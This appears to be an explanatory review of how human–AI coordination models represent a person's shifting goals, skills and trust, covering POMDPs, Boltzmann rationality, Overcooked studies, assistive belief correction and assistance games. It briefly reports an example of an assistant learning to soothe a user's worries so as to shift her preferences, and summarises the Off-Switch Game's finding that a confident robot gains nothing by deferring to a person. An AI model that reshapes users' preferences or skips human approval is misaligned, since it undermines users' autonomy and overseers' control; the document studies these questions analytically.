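# How human–AI coordination models represent the changing knowledge and goals of the human

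## What a coordination model says about the person

A human–AI coordination model is a mathematical description of joint work between a person and an AI system, which the system uses to compute what to do next. The AI system (the assistant, such as a chatbot, coding tool or robot) needs a description of the job, such as the files to edit or the obstacles to avoid. It also needs a description of the person, covering what they know, what they want and how much they trust the assistant. Most of the disagreement is about how to describe the person, especially whether they can change during the work.

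A programmer might spend a week building a payments tool with a coding assistant. On Monday they barely know the payments library, want careful code with tests, and accept most suggestions after a glance. On Tuesday a suggestion charges a test customer twice, so the programmer starts reading every line and asking for explanations, and learns the library by doing so. On Wednesday evening a client asks for a demo by Friday, so the programmer now wants something that runs and stops asking for tests. By Thursday, after two days of good suggestions, the programmer is checking them less. The client's request changed the programmer's goal, while the assistant's output contributed to what the programmer learned and to how their reliance on it fell and recovered.

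*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) opens with a developer whose reliance dips and recovers in much this way. Usage data suggest that an assistant with the wrong idea of the person's aim will make most of the detailed choices on that basis. In about 400,000 sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews usage records in which experienced Claude Code users more often let the assistant act without asking, and also interrupt it more often. A model that represents reliance as a single level of trust would have trouble producing both behaviors.

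### The decision problem

Coordination models usually start from the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard version. It has a set of states $S$, each describing the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not help to predict what comes next. It also has a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$, which scores each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

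For the coding assistant, the state includes the code and test results, which it can read, and the human state, which it can't. The human state is whatever the model places inside the programmer that affects what they do or how they judge the result. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles this by adding a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. An observation can be a message from the programmer, an edit, or an hour of silence.

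Since the assistant can't see the whole state, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it computes a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each current state, based on where things probably stood before and what the assistant did. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues work through the example of a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the only one that looks different. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of the other squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and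 it does not see the goal. Its belief in the three ordinary squares, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it is probably in the easternmost square.

A policy in a POMDP selects actions based on beliefs. It treats actions that gather information like any others, so whether the assistant asks the programmer a question or writes code depends on how the value of the answer compares with the delay.

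People are hard to observe because what they report can differ from what they do. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, half of them AI users, and surveyed 62 professionals. In the logs, AI users wrote substantially more code, deleted significantly more, and switched contexts more often. The survey respondents reported higher productivity and little other change. Sergeyuk and colleagues point out that logs and surveys measure different things, so a designer who specifies $O$ has to decide how each relates to the human state.

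### How choices become evidence

To learn anything from the programmer's behaviour, the assistant needs a rule that connects what a person wants to what they do. The usual one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a_H \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_H(s,a_H))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, Q_H(s,a'))}$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's action, and the sum runs over every action $a'$ open to them. $Q_H(s,a_H)$ is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and act well afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. Suppose asking for tests is worth one unit more than not asking. With $\beta = 1$ the odds in favour of asking are about 2.7 to 1, and with $\beta = 3$ they are about 20 to 1. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann rational", after the distribution of the same form in physics. *Rationalizing Boltzmann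 Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes the rule as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The assistant can use this model as part of its observation function, then apply Bayes' rule to infer what the person wants from what they choose.

The Boltzmann rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on which other options are available. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that Luce's axiom implies people choose each option in proportion to some positive measure of its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the formula above follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same rule by assuming that a person settles for an expected reward that falls short of the best available by some amount $\epsilon$.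 Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

Luce's axiom also makes the rule give wrong probabilities when options are similar. If a menu offers "write tests" and "skip tests" and the programmer values them equally, the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second button that does exactly what "write tests" does raises the probability of ending up with tests to two thirds, though the programmer has not changed. Pitis accepts the axiom for independent options and rejects it for similar or correlated ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that random noise around the best choice does not cover all the ways people fall short of it.

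Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning. A designer who wants the modelled person to learn has to add learning, for instance by letting the person's estimate of the rewards improve over time or by letting $\beta$ grow. If both stay fixed, the assistant may treat the programmer's ignorance of the library on Monday as evidence about what the programmer wants.

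### Four ways to represent a human quantity

The quantity of interest, $h$, could be the programmer's aim, their skill, or their trust in the assistant. A designer can put $h$ into the model in four ways.

| Representation | Rule for $h$ | The programmer's aim, written this way |
|---|---|---|
| Known constant | One value, given in advance | The programmer always wants tests |
| Fixed unknown | $h_{t+1} = h_t$, value unknown to the assistant | The aim is careful code or quick code all week, and the assistant must find out which |
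| State that changes by itself | $P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t)$ | A client may call on any evening and change the aim |
| State that the assistant's actions change | $P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ | A run of quick patches from the assistant may wear down the wish for tests |

Models in robotics often treat the person as a known constant. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) describes autonomous cars whose planners predict that a human driver will brake whenever the car merges in front of them. This works for the first few merges, but then drivers adapt, and some speed up to block the car.

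*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats the person's objective as unknown but fixed. A person corrects a robot by hand during a task, and the robot treats each correction as evidence about a hidden parameter $\theta$, which represents the objective (what the person wants achieved, usually written as a reward function). The parameter is part of a POMDP's state, but the person's pushes and pulls don't change it. Assistance games, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows, usually also treat the objective as fixed.

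It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person's state changed by itself or the assistant changed it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. Her tastes may have drifted by themselves. Carroll and colleagues then add that the assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, had learned to soothe her worries about her health. Her requests can be word for word the same in both versions.

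Models of the last kind vary in what they let the assistant change. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) surveys one that represents the person only by a hidden level of trust. The model's designers learned from interaction data how trust changes, and used this to predict when someone would step in while a robot cleared a table. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) uses two hidden variables for a driver who meets a robot car: a strategy that can shift from moment to moment, such as the weight on progress against safety, and a slower-changing belief about what the robot is like. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), the parameter that represents the person changes with what the person observes. The robot's actions affect those observations, so the robot can change the person indirectly.

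*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measures how an assistant changes a person's skill. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then with paid hints available to some of them, then alone again. Each hint revealed the position of one object, and the price was random. From the first phase to the last, people without access to hints improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66 and those with cheap hints by 1.32. The difference between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). In a model that treats ability as a hidden, changing quantity, gains were larger among people who spent more of their time working before they asked for help, but the number of requests made no clear difference. Participants chose how long to persist, so this pattern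 can't establish that persistence caused the larger gains. Practice alone clearly raised skill, and hints may have slowed the rise. If they did, skill in a coordination model would be a state that changes with both practice and the assistant's help.

In the last three rows of the table, the simpler models are formally special cases of the more general ones. A fixed unknown is a changing state whose probability of change is zero, and a state that changes by itself is one on which the assistant's actions have no effect. A POMDP can represent all three, so a paper's use of one reveals little about how the model's designers see the person. The transition function reveals more, because it specifies whether the person's state can change and whether the assistant's actions affect it.

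### A moving estimate and a moving person

Suppose a programmer wants either careful code or quick code, and an assistant starts the week by giving each aim a 50% probability. A programmer who wants careful code asks for tests on 80% of days, and one who wants quick code asks on 30%. This programmer asks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but not on Thursday or Friday. One version of the assistant assumes the aim stays fixed, while the other allows a 10% chance each night that it switches. Both apply Bayes' rule to the same five days, and the table gives their probability that the programmer wants careful code.

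| Day | Asks for tests? | Fixed unknown | Changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tuesday | yes | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Wednesday | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Thursday | no | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Friday | no | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The estimate in the third column changes every day, even though that model treats the aim as fixed. The model gives every day equal weight, so the final figure would still be 0.61 if the days were in a different order. The other version gives older evidence less weight because the aim may have changed since. Given the client's call on Wednesday evening, its final estimate is much closer to the truth. If the programmer had wanted careful code all week and just skipped two days, 0.61 would have been the better estimate.

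The person's estimate of their own reward can also change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. The viewer's estimate improves along the way, and the recommender's improves from watching the viewer. The viewer's knowledge and behaviour both change, while the true reward remains fixed and unknown.

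Much of the confusion over "static" models comes from treating different meanings of the word as the same. Sagheb and colleagues call a model of the person static when it assumes that the person always responds to a given robot behaviour in the same way. Carroll and colleagues use the word for a reward function that does not change, and Chen and colleagues use it for preferences that do not depend on the history of the interaction. None of these uses implies that the assistant has stopped learning.

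### What there is to align

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) classifies work in the field by what the assistant and the person are meant to align on. According to the paper, earlier work typically aligned them either on task information, meaning the facts about the job and its surroundings that both need in order to act together, or on a fixed objective. The paper proposes instead that the assistant keep its belief aligned with the person's changing state, including trust, expectations and comfort, and help steer that state. In the payments tool example, aligning on task information would ensure that both sides know about the double charge. Aligning on a fixed objective would have the assistant work out that the programmer wants tests. Under the paper's proposal, the assistant would also have to notice when the programmer stops wanting tests and when they stop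 checking.

Tsoi and colleagues give this description of earlier work in a short paper for a conference track on speculative ideas, and it relies heavily on the word "typically". Robotics researchers were putting hidden mental states and changing trust into POMDPs years before. The categories also overlap, since two partners can hardly share task information without some idea of what the other already knows, and that knowledge grows as they work. To judge whether the older approaches leave out as much as the description implies, we need to look at what their models contain, starting with the ones built to share facts about the task.

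## The case for aligning on task information

When the coding assistant's suggestion charges a test customer twice, the programmer and the assistant share the goal of charging once, but the programmer misunderstands what the code does. The case for aligning on task information starts from failures like this, where partners agree on the goal but act on different understandings of the situation. These are also the failures an assistant can do most to fix, because anyone can run the payment code and count the charges. No comparable test measures how far the programmer trusts the assistant, and asking may not settle it, since Sergeyuk and colleagues found that surveys and editor logs didn't match.

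An assistant that reports only facts also doesn't need to infer the person's goals. It can report the double charge without working out whether the programmer would rather fix it now or show the client something by Friday.

### What teammates have in common

Researchers who study human teams call the common picture a shared mental model. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) credits the early synthesis of the idea to Cannon-Bowers and colleagues in 1993, who described knowledge structures that team members hold in common. That knowledge covers the task (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints and likely actions) and the team (roles, norms, expertise and capabilities). According to *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), these models develop through shared training, briefings and repeated work, and they let people anticipate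 a teammate's needs with little explicit communication. Team members don't all have to know the same things. For example, a statistician who can't write the data pipeline should still know who can.

The 1993 list already includes goals and teammates' likely actions, so this tradition has always covered more than facts about the job. But it mostly treats goals and likely actions as things for the team to know, and the list doesn't include trust or comfort.

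Practising together takes time, and an assistant often meets a person for the first time in the middle of a job. Teammates usually practise together or settle a "locker room agreement" beforehand. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduced the problem now called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent "must collaborate without pre-coordination" with teammates programmed by other people. They called for agents that could cooperate with many types of teammate, since nobody can fix the team's strategy in advance.

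*Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) later expanded the agent's role. The agent knows more about the environment than its teammate and tries to influence the teammate's behaviour to get the best joint result. The teammate's behaviour can change, but the joint payoff that defines "best" stays the same.

### Cooking with strangers

Much of the experimental work on unfamiliar partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and deliver it for 20 points. Both players get the points and know the rules, so each only has to work out what the other will do.

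Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this version to test whether self-play, in which an AI learns by playing with copies of itself, prepares it to work with people. Self-play had worked well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In their competitive example, the AI expects 3 points and gets 7 because the person plays badly. In their cooperative example, the AI aims for 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and both end up with 1.

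The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained an AI to play alongside this imitation of a person. They used the other half of the recordings to train a second imitation, which served as the test partner. In simulation, AIs trained only with other AIs scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner. The AI trained with the first imitation did far better with that partner.

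Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with one of three AIs, and each person played all five kitchens. The AI trained on human play beat both alternatives in three kitchens and did about as well as the better one in the other two. The overall difference between AIs was statistically significant ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$), though smaller than in simulation. In one kitchen, the self-play AI had learned to use only the top pot, and it waited for soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one.

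The human model in this experiment is stationary. In a given situation, it takes each action with the same probability however long the game has lasted, and its goal of delivering soup is also fixed. Real players learned during the games. For example, they worked out which way the self-play AI kept trying to walk and got out of its way. Carroll and colleagues point out that their AI could not take advantage of this learning because the human model it had trained with never adapted.

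The field has since moved away from needing recordings of people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, nearly all in kitchens the AI already knows. Their system trains a group of AIs on many randomly generated kitchens, then trains another AI to work with that group, including copies saved early in training, which play badly. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens this final AI had never seen, it scored higher than five other methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training one AI on many layouts might make self-play more viable.

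The system also estimates how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could predict from its internal state whether an AI partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the prediction improved as the game went on. When the partners were people, the same estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. In one situation, the AI put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, because it could count on the partner to fill the other. With a weak partner, it put the onion where it would complete at least one soup. In the previous section's terms, skill here is a fixed unknown, because the training partners have stopped learning by the time the AI plays with them. The AI therefore never practises with someone who is getting better at the game.

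AIs now coordinate well with unfamiliar AIs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a program that plays a harder version of Overcooked, then paired programs from separate runs, without testing any with human partners. On a layout where partners have to settle on a convention during play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points together, while the best of four earlier methods listed for comparison averaged 23.

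There is still a gap between AI partners and human ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played the original game, and human–AI pairs generally scored below pairs of AIs. The paper attributes this to differences in the players' experience. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from one episode to the next, while the scores of human–AI pairs stayed level. People playing with the AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the score. A level score therefore doesn't show that the person has stayed the same.

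The best recent evidence that information alone can repair coordination comes from another game, Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, so a lot depends on what a hint means. Chirra and colleagues tested programs with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with this bot when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.25 when it had one. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The game's aim was the same in both conditions, so the description probably accounts for most of the gain. Knowing a convention is useful if the partner follows it, but the description did not help with two other bots, trained on human games, where the score was 19.34 without it and 18.17 with it.

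### Matching the person's beliefs to the assistant's

In these games the assistant learns to predict the person but doesn't try to correct the person's beliefs. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) introduces a method that tries to correct them, called assistive state estimation. It is for people who get poor information about their surroundings, for example from a delayed video feed or a phone that reads out the names of nearby objects. Because the person's beliefs are hard to change directly, the assistant changes what the person observes.

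At each step the assistant takes in the true observations and updates its own belief $b$ about the state of the world, using Bayes' rule or a trained network. It also keeps a model $\hat b_H$ of how the user's belief would respond to anything it might show them. It then picks the observation $\tilde o_t$ that brings the two beliefs closest together:

$$\tilde o_t = \arg\min_{\tilde o}\; D_{KL}\big(\, b(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) \;\big\|\; \hat b_H(s_t \mid \tilde o_{0:t-1}, \tilde o, a_{0:t-1}) \,\big)$$

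Here $o_{0:t}$ are the true observations so far, $\tilde o_{0:t-1}$ are the observations the user has already seen, and $a_{0:t-1}$ are the user's actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are the same and large when the user gives little probability to states that the assistant considers likely.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the user is in the kitchen and a 10% chance that they are in the office. Mentioning a plant would leave the user at 50–50, with a divergence of 0.37 between the assistant's belief and the user's. Mentioning a stove would bring the user to 85% for the kitchen and reduce the divergence to 0.01, so the assistant mentions the stove. If the user doesn't know where the stove is, the message is useless, so the assistant needs some way to find out whether they know.

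It does so by working backwards from what the user did. After each attempt, the assistant asks what the user was trying to do and computes a near-optimal policy $\pi$ for that task. It assumes that the user acted sensibly given what they believed:

$$p(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1};\theta) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, b_\theta(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})\, ds_t$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes how the user forms beliefs, for instance how much weight they give to a certain kind of landmark. The assistant chooses the $\theta$ that makes all the recorded actions most likely. A user who walks away from the goal after hearing about the stove probably didn't know where the stove was. Once the assistant has learned $\theta$, it no longer needs to know the user's task, because it gives them an accurate picture and they decide what to do.

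Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. Reddy and colleagues assumed they already knew the user's limitation in the first two tasks, while the assistant had to learn it in the other two.

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Sees one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% accuracy, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
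| Driving game | Video that keeps freezing | Showed a prediction of the current view | Higher scores ($p<.001$) |
| Finding the way on a grid | Some landmarks missing from the user's map | Named only landmarks the user could place | Reached the goal faster ($p<.01$) |
| Landing a spacecraft | Seems to underestimate tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Less tilt on average ($p<.05$) |

The grid task is the best check on the learning step because the experimenters removed the landmarks themselves, so they knew what the assistant should learn. The assistant learned that users ignored those landmarks. A version without the learning step kept naming them and did worse.

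The results don't establish that the users' beliefs became more accurate. Reddy and colleagues could not measure those beliefs, and they say that some other feature of the assistance might explain the improvement. They could measure the beliefs of simulated users, who had to find their way through a model of a real house. With assistance, the typical probability that these simulated users gave to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%, and their success rate rose from 73% to 100%. In the grid and landing tasks, everyone practised without the assistance before using it, so practice could also have helped. Reddy and colleagues argue that practice was not the main cause, since performance was fairly flat beforehand and improved sharply once the assistance began.

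The user's beliefs about the world change at every step, and the method is designed to change them. The model treats the rule by which the user turns observations into beliefs, $\theta$, as fixed, though the assistant doesn't know it at first. It also holds constant the user's policy for a given task, and with it the goal during each attempt. Reddy and colleagues state this assumption and add that when users did adapt, it tended to help.

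Aligning on task information might not always help. In the landing game, the assistant displays a false angle so that a person who misreads angles will infer the true one. A pilot who learned to read the indicator properly would then see too much tilt and overcorrect. The assistant would keep learning from new attempts, but it weights all past attempts equally, so the pilot's early mistakes would still affect its estimate. The false display also weakens the argument from checkable facts, since a pilot who checked the indicator against the spacecraft would find it wrong.

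### What the person thinks the AI is doing

Some of the facts partners need are about each other. Suppose a person and an AI must fetch a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and can't talk. The person is closer to the hydrant. An AI that expects the person to take the hydrant whatever the AI does will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant and count on them to notice and fetch the extinguisher. This example comes from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), where "intention" means only the goal the AI is heading for.

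Yu and colleagues adapt an idea from economics called level-$k$ reasoning. A level-0 player ignores everyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level-0 and works out what they are after. In the standard version, level-0 players act optimally. Yu and colleagues replace them with a network trained on how people actually moved, then model the person's belief about the AI's goal $g$ as

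$$B(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \lambda(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

where $\lambda(g)$ is what the person thought at the start and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is how likely they think each move would be if the AI had that goal. If a step is twice as likely from a player heading for the star as from one heading for the triangle, a person who began at 50–50 should be at 67% for the star after one such step and 80% after two.

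In the experiments, a person and an AI moved on a small grid and scored if both reached a star or both reached a triangle. Assuming that people take the shortest path predicted only 45% of the moves made by 190 people, while the trained network predicted 79%. Then 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed the player's goal. They were right about 55% to 60% of the time when the AI's moves were not meant to be readable, which is little better than chance. They did much better when the AI's training had rewarded moves that the belief model could interpret.

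In the main test, Yu and colleagues assigned each of 400 people to one of five AIs. The AI trained with a simulated partner that infers its intentions scored highest, significantly above one trained with a model of human behaviour alone. In one layout, this AI moved up at once towards the star, and 10 of its 12 partners went to the star too. The self-play AI moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same kind of goal.

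The gain depends on people making the inference. With a simulated partner who paid no attention to the AI, the belief-based AI scored 0.58, while the AI trained on behaviour alone scored 0.63. The belief model is only a rough guide to what people think. When 200 people stated their guesses in a simpler grid, the model matched 57.6% of their answers, while assuming that everyone guessed correctly would have matched 59.4%. This supports the claim that inner states are hard to check, even though modelling them improved the teamwork.

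The person's belief about the AI's goal changes with every move, but the rule for interpreting moves and the model of how people act once they have a goal stay fixed. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because people may get better at reading an AI after long exposure to it. Models in which people learn how a robot works do not make this assumption.

### When the shared picture goes out of date

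All of these tasks are over within minutes. One objection, from research on teams that work with AI for months, is that shared understanding goes out of date. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team, a machine learning team and their own group, and describe a cycle in which people build a common basis for action, act on it, diverge in their understanding and have to rebuild it. The scientific team kept a repository of notes, specifications and earlier work for both people and AI agents, but the repository didn't flag changes and people didn't always check it. Members of the machine learning team thought they shared an objective but had slightly different ideas of priorities and success, which they often discovered only at the next meeting. In the researchers' own group, the written goals weren't updated as people's thinking changed in conversation, and the AI agents consulted the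 written goals first.

Lou and colleagues go further and suggest that repeated updating may make partners' understanding diverge. An AI's early output can anchor how a person understands a task and make them less likely to look for errors, so later exchanges may build on a mistake. They also note that partners can agree on every current fact and still expect different things to happen, or weigh the risks differently. Their paper is a commentary that proposes research questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindley and colleagues observed real work, but in small groups that included themselves, and they have not yet tested their framework.

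A defender of task information can answer that aligning on facts is a continuing process. Reddy and colleagues' assistant recomputes both beliefs at every step. The written goals became outdated because nobody updated them. A system can help by recording when someone last confirmed a goal and asking again before an action that is hard to undo. The scientific team had a working version of this, in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time before any analysis began. Three team members gave three different answers to one of the questions. Lindley and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Seo and colleagues that used Bayes' rule to detect mismatched mental models from people's actions in simulated healthcare tasks.

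The reply is convincing for facts about the job, such as the client's new deadline, which can be in the project file by Thursday morning. But the file won't show whether the programmer still wants tests. The assistant has to ask, or infer it from what the programmer does, which means estimating an objective.

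## The case for aligning on a fixed, unknown objective

An AI assistant can treat a programmer's goal as fixed but unknown, so that every request, edit and complaint is evidence about the same goal. If the programmer stops asking for tests partway through a job, for example, the assistant can't look up the reason, but it can still learn from the change. Success is also well defined, because the whole job is scored against one objective, even if the assistant can't see the score until the end.

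The assistant's uncertainty is useful as well, since it gives the assistant a reason to check with the person before acting.

### Why an unsure assistant checks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it.

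Suppose a coding assistant could push a change to the live payments system. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the change is worth 10 to the programmer and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Pushing it at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the programmer will allow a good change and stop a bad one. In general, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

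where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The incentive to wait depends on the person's judgement. If the programmer caught every bad change but also blocked more than half of the good ones, waiting would be worth less than 4 and the assistant would go ahead without asking. An assistant that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring the person is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car's passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool.

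The game ends after one decision, so it doesn't matter whether the programmer will want the same thing next week. This argument for deferring requires the objective to be unknown, but doesn't require it to be fixed.

Checking takes up the person's time, so the assistant also has to decide when a question is worth asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compare the expected value of acting now with that of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking. Suppose the right version of some code is worth 10, the wrong version is worth nothing, and the penalty is 1. If two versions are equally likely, acting is worth 5 and asking is worth 9. If the assistant is already 95% sure, acting is worth 9.5 and it shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask if a wrong first attempt is harmless and the programmer can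 correct it for a penalty of 1, since acting is then worth 9.5 even when the two versions are equally likely.

The REVOIR system uses a language model to propose possible intents and simulate the person's answers. In tests with simulated users on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Each user's intent stays the same throughout, but this seems to be a simplifying assumption. If intents could change, an answer that would soon be out of date would be less useful.

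### Watching for a hidden goal

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions. In their hidden-goal Markov decision process, the person starts each episode by choosing a goal $g$ from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, then takes turns with the assistant until they reach it. The assistant sees the state $s$ and the person's actions, but not the goal. The model includes the person's policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, which gives the probability of each action in a given state for a given goal, so the assistant can update its belief about $g$ by Bayes' rule. This is a POMDP whose only hidden part is $g$, which stays fixed within each episode.

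Twelve computer science students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they walked through a grid of rooms to collect wood, food or gold, while the assistant tried to open the next door they needed. It saved them 51% to 55% of the actions they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other, a cooking game with eight recipes, the assistant saved 54% to 64%.

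Fern and colleagues prove that even with a fixed goal, the general problem is in the worst case as hard as planning in POMDPs. But a fixed goal does allow a guarantee in a simpler version, where the person is competent and unhelpful actions do no harm. There, an assistant that always helps with the most likely next action falls short of one that knows the goal by, on average, at most the entropy of the goal distribution. For eight equally likely recipes the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses on average at most about three chances to help, however long the recipes are. This result seems to depend on the goal staying fixed. The assistant's mistakes run out because each one narrows down the goal, and if the person could switch recipes halfway, the mistakes could start again.

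### A person who knows the assistant is learning

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with a policy that the assistant has to predict. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a second player who can choose actions for what the robot will learn from them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act as if nobody were learning from it. The cooperative version, CIRL, is the original form of the assistance game. It consists of

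$$\langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

Here $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the person and the robot, and $\Theta$ is a set of "static reward parameters". The starting state and the parameter $\theta$ come from the distribution $P_0$, and only the person sees $\theta$. At every step, the person and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$.

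Problems in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that says what to do for each possible $\theta$. The person follows the rule, and the coordinator updates a belief about $\theta$ from the action they take:

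$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,\theta)$$

This turns the game into a POMDP for a single decision maker, the coordinator, with $|S|\times|\Theta|$ states. Since everyone can see $s$, only $\theta$ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The POMDP can still be very hard to solve, because the coordinator has to choose among rules that specify the person's action for every possible $\theta$.

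The proof relies on the person learning $\theta$ once, at the start. A person whose $\theta$ kept changing would keep gaining private information, so the theorem as stated would not apply. Assistance games in general do not require this assumption, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the hidden preference differ from round to round.

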